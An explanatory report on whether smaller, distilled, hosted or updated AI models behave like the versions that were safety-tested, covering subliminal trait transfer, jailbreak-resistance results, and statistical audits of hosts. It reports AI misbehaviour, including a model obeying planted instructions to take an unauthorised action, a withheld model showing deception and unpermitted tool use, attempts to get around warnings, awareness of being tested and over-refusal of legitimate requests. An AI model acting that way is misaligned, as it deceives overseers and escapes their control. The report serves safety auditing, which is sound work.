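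Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5 7B. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found it in Gemma 3 4B. Teachers can pass on harmful traits as well as harmless ones like a love of cats. In another experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a misaligned teacher passed on its misalignment through number sequences, even after the researchers had filtered out references to the trait. But Cloud and colleagues did not observe the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models.

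A short calculation shows why a shared starting model matters. Let both models start with the weights θ, and let d be the small change to those weights that gave the teacher its trait. For some unrelated prompt, let J be the matrix of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J·d. One small training step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by

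Δ = η · Jᵀ · J · d

where η is the size of the step. To find out whether this moves the student in the teacher's direction, multiply it by d:

d · Δ = η · ‖J·d‖²

The right-hand side contains a square, so it can't be negative. Whatever the prompt is about, the step either moves the student in the direction of the teacher's change or has no effect in that direction. Suppose the trait came from raising two weights by 0.1 each, and that the output on a number prompt rises by 2 for each unit of the first weight and by 1 for each unit of the second. The teacher's output is then 0.3 higher than the student's. With η = 0.1, training raises the student's weights by 0.06 and 0.03, which is 60% and 30% of the way to the teacher's values.

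If the student started from a different model than the teacher, the gap between their outputs would reflect every difference between the two networks, and closing that gap wouldn't necessarily reproduce d. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a small step from a shared starting point, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular trait will pass to the student in a long training run. The student could move towards the teacher mostly in weights that have little to do with the trait.

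*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* disputes how general the effect is, and its title attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't check whether the GPT results depended on LoRA, and the paper concentrates on open-weight models. If the title's claim is right, subliminal learning is a much smaller risk for developers who retrain all of a student's weights.

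*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) applies the idea to refusals. Its method weakens the teacher by shifting its activations along the refusal direction. At one layer, it replaces the activations h with

h̃ = h + α · v

where v is the refusal direction. A negative α suppresses refusals, and a more negative one suppresses them further. Researchers can therefore weaken the teacher by a chosen amount without retraining it, then measure how much each student loses. If the teacher's refusal rate fell by 40 points and the student's by 10, for instance, a quarter of the loss would have passed on. Cloud and colleagues had established that traits transfer but not how the transfer grows with the teacher's fault. This relationship matters because a commercial teacher is more likely to have a slight fault than to have lost all its refusals.

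Subliminal learning depends on the teacher and student sharing starting weights, so it is unlikely between a flagship and a small model that the developer pre-trained separately. It is more plausible when a developer trains a model on outputs from an earlier checkpoint of the same model. A 4-bit copy that learns from its 16-bit original, as the NVFP4 version of Laguna did, has nearly the same weights as its teacher. In that case, the effect would probably help, because it would pull the copy back towards the behaviour that the developer tested.

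### Smaller models in commercial families

Google reported in its Gemini 2.5 technical paper (2025) that it used distillation to train the Flash-size and smaller models. In its Gemini 3 model cards, it describes each Flash model only as "based on" another model, which could mean distillation, further training of the same weights, or something else. OpenAI says it used the same types of data and training for the cheaper GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, as for the flagship, GPT-6 Astra. It is unclear from Anthropic's disclosures whether its smaller Claude models are distilled, but its Claude 4 system card covers both Sonnet 4 and the larger Opus 4.

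The table shows how developers described these relations and which dangerous-capability tests they relied on.

| Model | Stated origin | Dangerous-capability tests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 students | Distilled from R1 | None published by DeepSeek |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Based on Gemini 3 Pro | Results for Gemini 3 Pro |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Based on Gemini 3 Flash | Results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, plus its own cyber tests |
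| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Based on Gemini 3.5 Flash | Results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, plus its own cyber tests |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Based on Gemini 3.6 Flash | Its own |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Based on Gemini 3.7 Flash | Results for Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| GPT-6 Sol | Same types of data and training as Astra | Its own |
| GPT-6 Luna | Same types of data and training as Astra | Its own, except the highest-level biology tests |

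### Gemini Flash

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), the company could rely on Gemini 3 Pro's results because Flash was less capable. Pro had not reached any of the company's "critical capability levels", the thresholds at which a model could contribute to severe harm.

By May 2026, Flash was no longer clearly the weaker model. In the benchmarks in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), Flash scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding in a terminal (76.2% to 70.3%) and much higher on knowledge work (1,656 to 1,314 Elo points), but lower on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of academic reasoning (40.2% to 44.4%). Google DeepMind still relied on Pro's results for the dangerous capabilities that its framework covers, judging that Flash had no material increase in them. It ran additional cyber tests because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the alert threshold,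 an early warning level, for cyber capabilities.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) repeats this reasoning for a model that solved 49% of the tasks on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, compared with 12% for 3.1 Pro. Flash again scored below the critical level for cyber capabilities in the additional tests.

Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro but kept releasing Flash models. Android Authority counted three in six weeks, with no sign of a new frontier model. The second, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had its own full set of dangerous-capability tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model reached no critical level but did reach the alert thresholds for cyber and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some expert testers obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both weapons scenarios. The company placed the model below the critical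 level because average scores were modest and some details came out only when an expert steered the conversation.

The same tests found that 3.7 Flash was better than 3.1 Pro at situational awareness, which includes noticing that it is being tested. Reusing 3.1 Pro's results again would not have shown this. The 3.5 and 3.6 cards mention an earlier alert only for cyber, so the weapons result may have been new as well.

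About three weeks later, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash and relied on the results for 3.7, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) also includes new behavioural tests. Violations of the company's safety policies rose by 5.4 percentage points in languages other than English, which it called a slight regression. It published only the change, not the rates, so readers can't tell whether violations rose from 1% to 6.4% or from 20% to 25.4%. Staff reviewed the flagged answers and found that they were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious.

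All these behavioural scores compare a Flash model with an earlier Flash model. Google DeepMind's red-teamers also compared the 2026 models with Gemini 3.1 Pro on issues outside the company's strict policies and found no egregious concerns, but the cards give no figures. Readers can therefore see how Flash's behaviour changes between releases, but not how closely it matches that of the larger model whose capability results were reused for Flash.

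### GPT-6 Sol and Luna

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which OpenAI extended when it released Sol and Luna, provides the missing comparison by giving results for all three models on the same tests. The jailbreak results come from a fixed set of attack prompts.

| Test | Astra | Sol | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to severe biology requests | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| Jailbreaks resisted, high-risk biology | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
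| Jailbreaks resisted, severe biology | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Jailbreaks resisted, severe violence | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Jailbreaks resisted, cyber | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

The three models were almost equally safe on the ordinary biology requests, but under jailbreak attacks Luna failed on 26.2% of the high-risk biology prompts and Astra on 2.7%. A customer who assumed Astra's results held for the whole family would greatly underestimate how often Luna fails under these attacks.

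Luna does, however, look much safer than the previous generation's GPT-5.6 Sol, which resisted only 5.8% of the same high-risk biology attacks. The comparison exaggerates the progress, because OpenAI used attacker models to design the prompts to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI also ran these tests without its production safeguards, so users of any of the three models would face additional barriers.

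The smallest model, Luna, wasn't always the least safe. It resisted more cyber attacks than Sol did, though OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse more requests, including legitimate ones. In another test, models with a browsing task could find a message board where other agents had posted improper instructions. Sol carried out a specified unauthorised action in 11% of the runs in which it found the board, while Astra and Luna never did. Luna found the board in 76% of runs, compared with at least 96% for the others.

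Dangerous capabilities didn't follow size exactly either. On four biology tests for OpenAI's highest risk level, Critical, both Astra and Sol stayed below the thresholds, but Sol came marginally closer than Astra on two. On one of those two, about packaging a virus used in gene therapy, Sol scored 0.534 and Astra 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. Differences this small are probably noise. The gap was large in cybersecurity, where Astra built working exploits for 31.5% of a set of recently disclosed vulnerabilities, Sol for at most 5.5% and Luna for none.

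OpenAI therefore treats Astra as Critical in cybersecurity and Sol and Luna as High, one level lower. It gave Sol and Luna the safeguards it had designed for the GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI ran the High-level biology tests on Luna but skipped the Critical ones because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol, an older and larger model, on every High-level test.

OpenAI has continued to document its smaller models separately. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a safety update for those two models, and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on refusals, jailbreaks and alignment for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra. In November, however, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covered a flagship model and its smaller counterpart together.

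### GPT-6.1 Sol and the withheld Astra

OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September 2026 and released the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol a day later, according to an AFP report cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*. The withheld model had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. OpenAI had also found problems with deception, and cases in which the model might continue a task or use outside tools without permission. OpenAI later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it holds back models like this one when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

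If OpenAI trained GPT-6.1 Sol on the outputs of Astra, the withheld model, some of these faults might have passed to it. OpenAI calls the model an upgrade to GPT-6 Sol in *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, but that doesn't establish whether it was distilled from Astra or trained on some of Astra's outputs.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* gives two of OpenAI's results that bear on the same kinds of fault.

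| Test (lower is safer) | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in a safety stress test of computer use | 17.4% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Attempts to get around a warning | 64.4% | 23.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-6.1 Sol is much safer than its predecessor, GPT-6 Sol, on both tests and somewhat less safe than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. GPT-6 Astra's rate of 17.4% on the warnings test also appears in its system card. The figures don't include the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, so they can't show how much the two GPT-6.1 models have in common, but they make it unlikely that GPT-6.1 Sol acquired the withheld model's faults in full. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.1 Sol produced fewer unauthorised outcomes than GPT-6 Sol and made no attempts to bypass an automated safety reviewer. OpenAI ran all of these tests itself.

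### Distillation without permission

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. It argued that models built this way are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards.

Part of this claim follows from how distillation works. A competitor can't copy classifiers that run outside the model, and if it wants Claude's programming ability, it will mostly collect answers about programming. The rest depends on whether the competitor then adds its own safety training. Such training was enough to make the R1 students safer than their base models on the two Chinese tasks.

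*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation* is the closest of these experiments to an independent test, because its student models learned from the answers of a closed commercial model. The students became less safe even though the researchers were trying to copy the teacher's refusals. But the study compared them with their own earlier versions, and none came from a company that Anthropic accused. A direct test would send the same harmful requests to an accused company's model and to a model of similar size and purpose that had not learned from Claude. If the two refused equally often, the missing safeguards would reflect how the company trains its models in general, whether or not it had copied Claude.

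## Do hosts of open-weight models serve what was tested?

Some hosts serve versions whose answers differ measurably from those of the published model. Outsiders can check this by running an open-weight model themselves and comparing its answers with a host's, which they can't do with a closed model. In 2024, researchers found such differences at 11 of 31 endpoints for Llama models, and in 2026 another team could tell apart 14 of 15 pairs of hosts that offered the same model. But most of these audits sent no harmful requests, so they can't show whether an endpoint refuses less often than the tested version.

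### Comparing two sets of answers

At ordinary temperature settings, a model answers the same prompt differently each time, so one unusual answer proves little. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare many answers at once. Their test has four steps:

1. The auditor chooses prompts, such as 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages, and asks the model to continue each one.
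2. The auditor collects about ten answers per prompt from the published weights and ten from the host, with the same sampling settings.
3. Software measures how similar the answers are within each set and between the two sets.
4. The auditor checks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

The third step uses a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 · E[k(p, q)]

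P stands for the answers that the published weights produce, and Q for the answers that the host produces. p and p′ are two answers drawn from P, q and q′ are two drawn from Q, and E means the average over many such pairs. The function k scores how similar two answers to the same prompt are. The version of k that worked best in the experiments counts the positions at which both answers have the same token.

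Suppose two reference answers match at 30% of positions on average, two host answers at 36%, and a reference answer and a host answer at 28%. The MMD is then 0.30 + 0.36 − 2 · 0.28 = 0.10. If the host ran the same model in the same way, all three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be near zero.

The auditor repeatedly draws two sets of answers from the reference model and computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between them, to find out how far from zero the MMD can get by chance. The auditor then flags a host if the MMD between its answers and the reference model's exceeds 95% of these values, so the test wrongly flags a faithful host about 5% of the time.

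A test's power is the probability that it detects a difference when there is one. Gao and colleagues measured it on five models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, which they either quantized or watermarked (added a hidden statistical pattern to the text). With about ten answers per prompt, the median power was 77.4%. The test was good at detecting 4-bit and 8-bit versions but poor at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training text was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

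Each audit cost less than a dollar in host fees. The Wikipedia prompts cost $0.14 on the most expensive endpoint, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on Microsoft's Azure. Generating the reference answers can cost much more. The 16-bit weights of Llama 3.1 405B need about 810 GB, so few auditors can run the model. Gao and colleagues published a million answers from five models, which other auditors can use instead of running those models.

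### One call per prompt

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) present a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the host but many from the reference model. In their experiments, they sent each of 100 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations once to the host and 100 times to the reference model.

The auditor scores every answer by how unlikely its tokens are under the reference model. At each position, the model ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens. An answer made up entirely of top-ranked tokens scores zero. The auditor then calculates the share of the 100 reference answers that score lower than the host's answer.

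If the host runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in this ordering. Over many prompts, the shares should therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [ (2i − 1)/(2n) − r(i) ]²

Here n is the number of prompts, r(i) is the i-th smallest share, and (2i − 1)/(2n) is where that share would fall if the shares were evenly spread. With four prompts, the even positions are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Shares of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give ω² = 0.023. Shares of 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.433, because the host's answers are consistently more surprising than the reference model's.

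Zhu and colleagues tried both tests on quantized models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. They had the quantized version answer varying shares of the requests, from none to all, and averaged the detection rate over those shares. A test that could not detect the quantized version would still average about 0.05, its false-alarm rate.

| Quantized model | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
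| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

Neither test could reliably detect the 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma. Gao and colleagues had more success at 8 bits, but under easier conditions. Their altered models answered every request, and they compared more answers, which were also longer (50 tokens rather than 30). They sampled at temperature 1 rather than 0.5, which gave them more varied text to compare.

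Both tests were much better at detecting deliberate changes to a model's behaviour. When Zhu and colleagues added a hidden system prompt designed to jailbreak Mistral or Gemma, the rank-based test scored between 0.858 and 0.895, even with ordinary user prompts. When they fine-tuned a model on 500 examples that included harmful answers, the test detected the change within the first pass through the data. These tests can catch gross tampering with a model's safety even if they miss the effects of 8-bit rounding.

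### Token probabilities and benchmark scores

Some hosts return token probabilities as well as text, and comparing these with the reference model's gives stronger evidence. Suppose the reference model begins a refusal with a probability of 55% and the host's version with 47.5%. From text alone, an auditor would need about 700 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With the probabilities, a few calls would be enough, because batching and hardware cause only small variations in them. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) track a model using a single token's average log-probability, so each check costs very little. But users usually can't obtain the probabilities of all possible tokens, and Zhu and colleagues give the top five as an example of what a host may provide.

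Comparing benchmark scores is the most familiar way to check whether a host serves the model that was tested, and one of the weakest. If a model gets 80% right on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, an auditor who compares only total scores can't rule out chance unless the two versions differ by about 3.5 percentage points. Rounding to 8 bits usually lowers the score by less than that. Zhu and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores alone can't reveal a covert substitution. They also report that Cai and colleagues (2025) found quantized substitutes hard to detect, including with methods that recognise a model from the way it writes.

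Even a different model can get a similar score. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5 7B because one reseller appeared to be serving Qwen2.5 7B under the name GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and Qwen2.5 7B scored 42.9%. Only AIME 2025, a competition mathematics test, separated them clearly, with GPT-4o-mini scoring 14.4% and Qwen2.5 7B scoring 3.3%.

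### Differences that ordinary prompts miss

A version that passes these tests can still treat some harmful requests differently. An audit with Wikipedia passages would not detect a version that continues those passages exactly as the original does but answers one in 50 of the harmful requests that the original refuses. Kaya's 8-bit versions, whose flips almost cancelled out in the average, show how this could happen. Those models had 3 to 4 billion parameters, about the size at which Zhu and colleagues found 8-bit versions hard to detect.

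Gao and colleagues' method would allow an auditor to test refusals directly, because the auditor chooses both the prompts and the similarity function. Let k be 1 if both answers are refusals and 0 otherwise. If the published weights refuse a request with probability a and the host's version refuses it with probability b, the three averages in the formula are a², b² and ab, and so

MMD = a² + b² − 2ab = (a − b)²

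The auditor averages the squared differences in refusal rate over all the requests, so changes in opposite directions can't cancel out. If the original always refuses the first of two requests and never the second, and the host's version does the reverse, both have a refusal rate of 50%, but the MMD is 1, its maximum. However, this function measures only refusals. Gao and colleagues warn that such coarse measures have less statistical power, and the auditor would also need a refusal detector that works equally well on both versions.

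### Llama endpoints in 2024

Gao and colleagues applied their test to nine hosts in the summer of 2024. They tested the 8B and 70B models of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 on the Wikipedia passages, and the 8B models also on programming problems and general instructions. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights, so a host that served the model faithfully at either precision should have passed.

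| Host | Llama models that failed |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 3 8B, 3.1 8B, 3 70B, 3.1 70B |
| Amazon Bedrock | 3 8B, 3.1 8B, 3.1 70B |
| Groq | 3.1 8B, 3.1 70B |
| Fireworks | 3.1 8B |
| Replicate | 3 70B |
| Anyscale, Azure, Deepinfra, Together | None |

Outputs from Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much, by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), as GPT-3.5 Turbo's differed from Llama 3 8B's. They were also less varied. When asked three times to continue a passage about a book of interviews, Perplexity's model gave the same publisher and year each time, while the reference model's answers differed. A lower temperature could reduce variety without any change to the weights, so the repeated answers don't show that Perplexity had quantized the model.

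Passing also doesn't show that a host served the model unmodified. Together had disclosed that it used quantization, and all its endpoints passed. Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together, though the researchers state that they did not share the work with any of the hosts before publishing it.

The results also depended on the prompts. Fireworks' Llama 3.1 8B passed on the Wikipedia passages but failed on the programming problems and the instructions. None of the three prompt sets was designed to test safety. The audit is more than two years old, and hosts have since changed their models and software, so customers can't use it to decide which hosts to trust now.

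### Audits in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Zhu and colleagues checked a few live endpoints for small models. The table gives the share of repeated trials in which each test found a difference between the endpoint and the same model run on their own hardware. They treated any share over 50% as a significant deviation.

| Model and host | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Novita | 98.8% | 99.6% |
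| Llama 3.2 3B, Nebius | 96.2% | 94.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Nebius | 31.2% | 43.2% |
| Mistral 7B, Hugging Face | 18.8% | 100% |
| The same three models on another type of GPU | 5.8% to 9.4% | 8.4% to 14.2% |

Both Llama endpoints clearly differed from the original. Gemma on Nebius stayed below the threshold but well above the variation between two types of GPU, so it may have differed slightly. The disagreement over Mistral arose only because Hugging Face's service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position, so almost none matched. After the researchers restored the space, the MMD test found a difference in only 21.1% of trials.

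*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) identifies models by asking them for random numbers. Language models are bad at producing these, and each is biased in its own way. One might answer 7 far more often than 2, for example, or avoid repeating a digit. The researchers collect answers from known models and train a classifier on 179 features of the text, such as how often each symbol appears and which symbols follow each other. They then send the same prompts to the endpoint being tested and combine the evidence from its answers.

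The error falls by roughly the same factor with each additional query. For example, if one query left an error of 20% and each further query halved it, six queries would bring it below 1%. In an experiment with 17 models on the OpenRouter marketplace, a single answer was enough to identify the right model 68% of the time, and 32 answers were enough 98% of the time. The queries cost very little because the prompts ask for only a few characters.

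When the researchers compared hosts of a single open-weight model on OpenRouter, the method distinguished 14 of 15 pairs. If these were all the pairs among six hosts, and the test results were correct, at most two hosts could have been serving the same version in the same way, so at least four differed from any one reference copy.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute the differences to quantization and to kernels, the low-level programs that do a model's arithmetic on a chip. This is plausible, especially since changing the temperature made little difference in their laboratory tests. But the hosts' answers can't show which of the two was responsible. They also can't show whether a difference was large enough to matter to users, since two hosts may produce slightly different random digits and still refuse the same requests.

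*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a test for relays, services that pass requests on to many models and hosts. If a relay's answers don't match the advertised model, the test looks for the candidate model whose usual answers are closest. An auditor could check for quantization in the same way, by comparing a host's answers with those of 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit copies of one model to see which they most resemble. If none of the copies match, the settings or the software are a more likely cause.

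### Moonshot's vendor verifier

Developers of open-weight models have reason to check hosts, since users may blame the model for a host's mistakes. Moonshot AI wrote in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across hosts and that customers could not easily check this. Its verifier tests tool calls, the structured requests a model sends to other software, for example to search a database.

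EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes a test that sends a fixed set of conversations to a host and compares the host's tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service. It measures whether the host's model calls a tool in the same conversations and whether each call has the correct format. The first measure is an F1 score, which falls when the host's model makes a tool call that Moonshot's doesn't, or misses one that Moonshot's makes. If Moonshot's version calls a tool in 1,000 conversations and the host's version in 900, with 850 in common, the F1 score is 2 · 850 / (1,000 + 900), or 89%.

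Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports results for Kimi K2 Thinking from 15 November 2025, in which Moonshot's standard service made 1,958 tool calls and Fireworks made 1,703, or 13% fewer. Every call from both had the correct format, so a customer who checked only the format would have missed that Fireworks' version differed in when it used tools. The verifier doesn't test refusals, which are also choices about how to respond.

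Moonshot later released a broader set of checks with Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes:

| Check | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Settings | Confirm that the host enforces the required temperature and other parameters |
| OCRBench | Find faults in image processing with a five-minute test |
| MMMU Pro | Test the preparation of varied images |
| AIME 2025 | Reveal cache bugs and losses from quantization in long answers |
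| Tool calls | Compare when and how the model calls tools |
| SWE-Bench | Test a complete programming task carried out by an agent |

Long answers are useful for finding small faults because errors accumulate. If a fault ruined one token in every 100,000, it would affect only 0.2% of 200-token answers. Moonshot allows up to 98,304 tokens for each AIME answer, and the same fault would affect 63% of answers that long. The full set of checks took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, far more computation than the statistical tests need. But customers can use the results to see how the system performs on tasks they care about, and often to identify which part of it has failed.

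None of the six checks covers refusals, jailbreaks or any other safety behaviour. A host could pass them all while serving a version that refuses less often than the one Moonshot released. Moonshot competes with the hosts it checks, and benefits if customers conclude that its own service is the most accurate. It has made most of the checks public, though not the SWE-Bench one, so hosts and customers can repeat them.

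### Settings, templates and software bugs

Quantization is only one possible reason a host's answers differ. After users reported strange benchmark scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot found that a large share of the cases came from wrong sampling settings. It then enforced a temperature of 1.0 on its own service and checked that users passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it. Less obvious differences remained, and Moonshot found they were widespread when it tested a range of hosts.

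A host could run Moonshot's own 4-bit file of Kimi K2 Thinking without quantizing it further and still return wrong answers because of its settings. Customers who assumed that a worse score meant the host had quantized the model further would often be mistaken.

The files that accompany the weights can also differ. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to make Kimi K2 call tools as reliably on vLLM as on Moonshot's service, where it had made thousands of calls without a formatting error. The article directs users to updated files for two Kimi K2 releases. A host that downloaded the model earlier and never updated it could therefore be running the right weights with outdated supporting files.

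One of those files usually holds the chat template. Developers train a model to refuse in conversations that follow its template, so a host that uses the wrong one could weaken refusals without changing the weights. A shorter context limit than the developer intended can also weaken refusals, because the host's software may drop the oldest part of a long conversation, which may include a system prompt with safety instructions.

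For gpt-oss, the right reference copy is the 4-bit file that OpenAI released. An auditor who used a 16-bit conversion instead could wrongly flag a host that serves the released weights. The models are also designed for a special chat format and let users set the amount of reasoning, and a host that ignores the format or the setting could get worse results even with the right weights.

### Responses to harmful requests

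The live audits by Gao and colleagues, by Zhu and colleagues and by Zhang, Zhang and Qin did not measure refusals, and neither did Moonshot's verifier. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues measured safety, but on "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers don't offer it, without documenting where the answers come from. They found that 187 research papers had used 17 of these services, and they tested three, which they call A, E and H.

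The safety tests used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and 50 from AdvBench, sent with four jailbreak methods to each reseller and to the developer's official service. GPT-4o-mini scored how harmful each answer was. The tests covered GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat, of which only DeepSeek-Chat has open weights.

The results for DeepSeek-Chat differed less from the official service's than those for the other two models did, and some were higher while others were lower. The researchers also used a tool called LLMmap to identify each reseller's model by comparing its answers to a set of questions with those of known models. They then ran Gao and colleagues' equality test on the harmful requests.

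| Reseller | Closest match for "DeepSeek-Chat" | Equality test on harmful requests | Harmfulness compared with the official service |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | An earlier DeepSeek V3 | Different on both sets | JailbreakBench: higher with one attack, lower with another. AdvBench: lower with one attack, similar with two |
| E | DeepSeek-Chat, but a poor match | No difference found | AdvBench: lower with one attack, similar with two |
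| H | Gemma 2 9B | Different on both sets | JailbreakBench: higher with one attack, lower with another. AdvBench: higher with at least one attack |

If H was really serving Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, no test results for DeepSeek-Chat applied to it. Swapping the model would be a much larger change than quantizing it. The match is evidence but not proof. LLMmap gave the right verdict 96% of the time on six endpoints whose models the researchers knew. A mismatch also doesn't show whether the reseller intended to deceive anyone.

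The equality test's results for Gemini 2.5 Flash depended on the choice of prompts. LLMmap identified the right model at all three resellers, and the equality test found no difference at any of them on the AIME mathematics questions. But it found a difference at all three on both sets of harmful requests. This could be partly because AIME has only 30 questions, which gives the test less data. Still, an auditor who had used only the mathematics questions would have passed three services that responded differently to harmful requests.

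With the strongest attack, the official Gemini service scored 0.90 for harmfulness on JailbreakBench and the resellers about 0.67. The resellers aren't necessarily safer, because their accuracy on medical exam questions had fallen from 84% to about 37%. The attack disguises the request by reversing its characters, and a less capable version may have failed to understand it. For GPT-5 mini, reseller A's score under a different attack was double the official one, but both were low (0.04 and 0.02).

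These findings provide little evidence about the hosts that most customers of open-weight models use, because Zhang, Jiang and colleagues deliberately excluded marketplaces such as OpenRouter and cloud services with documented routes. For DeepSeek-Chat, they compared resellers with DeepSeek's own service rather than with the published weights, and that service may itself differ from the tested version.

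## Do closed models stay the same after they are tested?

Outsiders don't have a closed model's weights, so they can only compare the service with its own past answers or with an earlier published score. A difference shows that something changed, but not what. Even a service that has not changed since the first measurement may never have matched the version that the developer tested for safety. The best-documented changes are in the quality of answers, and there is much less evidence about refusals.

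### OpenAI's o3 before and after release

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, tests models on ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. In December 2024, it tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on the first version of the puzzles. The preview scored 76% with limited computation and 88% without the limit, while GPT-4o had scored 5%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

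OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports much lower scores on the same kind of test, 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. Seven of the 100 answers at medium never arrived and were counted as wrong, but the score would have been only 60% if all seven had been right. At the high setting, o3 returned 37 of the 100 answers and got 82% of those right, but this figure can't be compared with the others because the easier tasks tended to finish first.

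OpenAI confirmed that the public o3 was a different model from the preview. The public version had less compute for each task, could process images and was fine-tuned further for chat and other products. OpenAI also said that the preview had been trained on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, while the public model had not been trained on it directly. Any of these differences, except perhaps the image processing, could plausibly have lowered the score, and ARC Prize could not measure how much each contributed.

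ARC-AGI doesn't measure safety, but a dangerous-capability test on such a preview would probably also overstate what the public model could do at ordinary settings. It would be weak evidence about refusals too, because chat fine-tuning is one of the stages at which developers change how a model responds to harmful requests.

### The cheaper o3

In June 2025, OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80%, and some users suspected that it had replaced the model with a weaker or quantized one. OpenAI attributed the cut to more efficient serving software and wrote, in a post reproduced by LatestLY, "Same exact model—just cheaper." ARC Prize then retested the version of o3 dated 16 April 2025 and, as quoted by Digitpatrox, "observed no difference in performance" from the original results.

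This makes it unlikely that OpenAI had switched to a much weaker model, but it can't rule out a small change. If ARC Prize ran the same 100 tasks once before and once after the price cut, and the model scored about 50%, the two scores would have to differ by about 14 percentage points to rule out chance. Comparing the answers task by task could reveal a somewhat smaller difference, but rounding to 8 bits usually lowers scores by far less than that. The puzzles also contain no harmful requests, so they don't test whether the model would refuse them.

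Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, wrote of the cheaper model, "Not quantized. Weights are the same," in a comment that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) republished. Sanders added that OpenAI never silently changes models in its API and would release a changed model under a new name. He made an exception for chatgpt-4o-latest, a name that OpenAI could point to newer versions.

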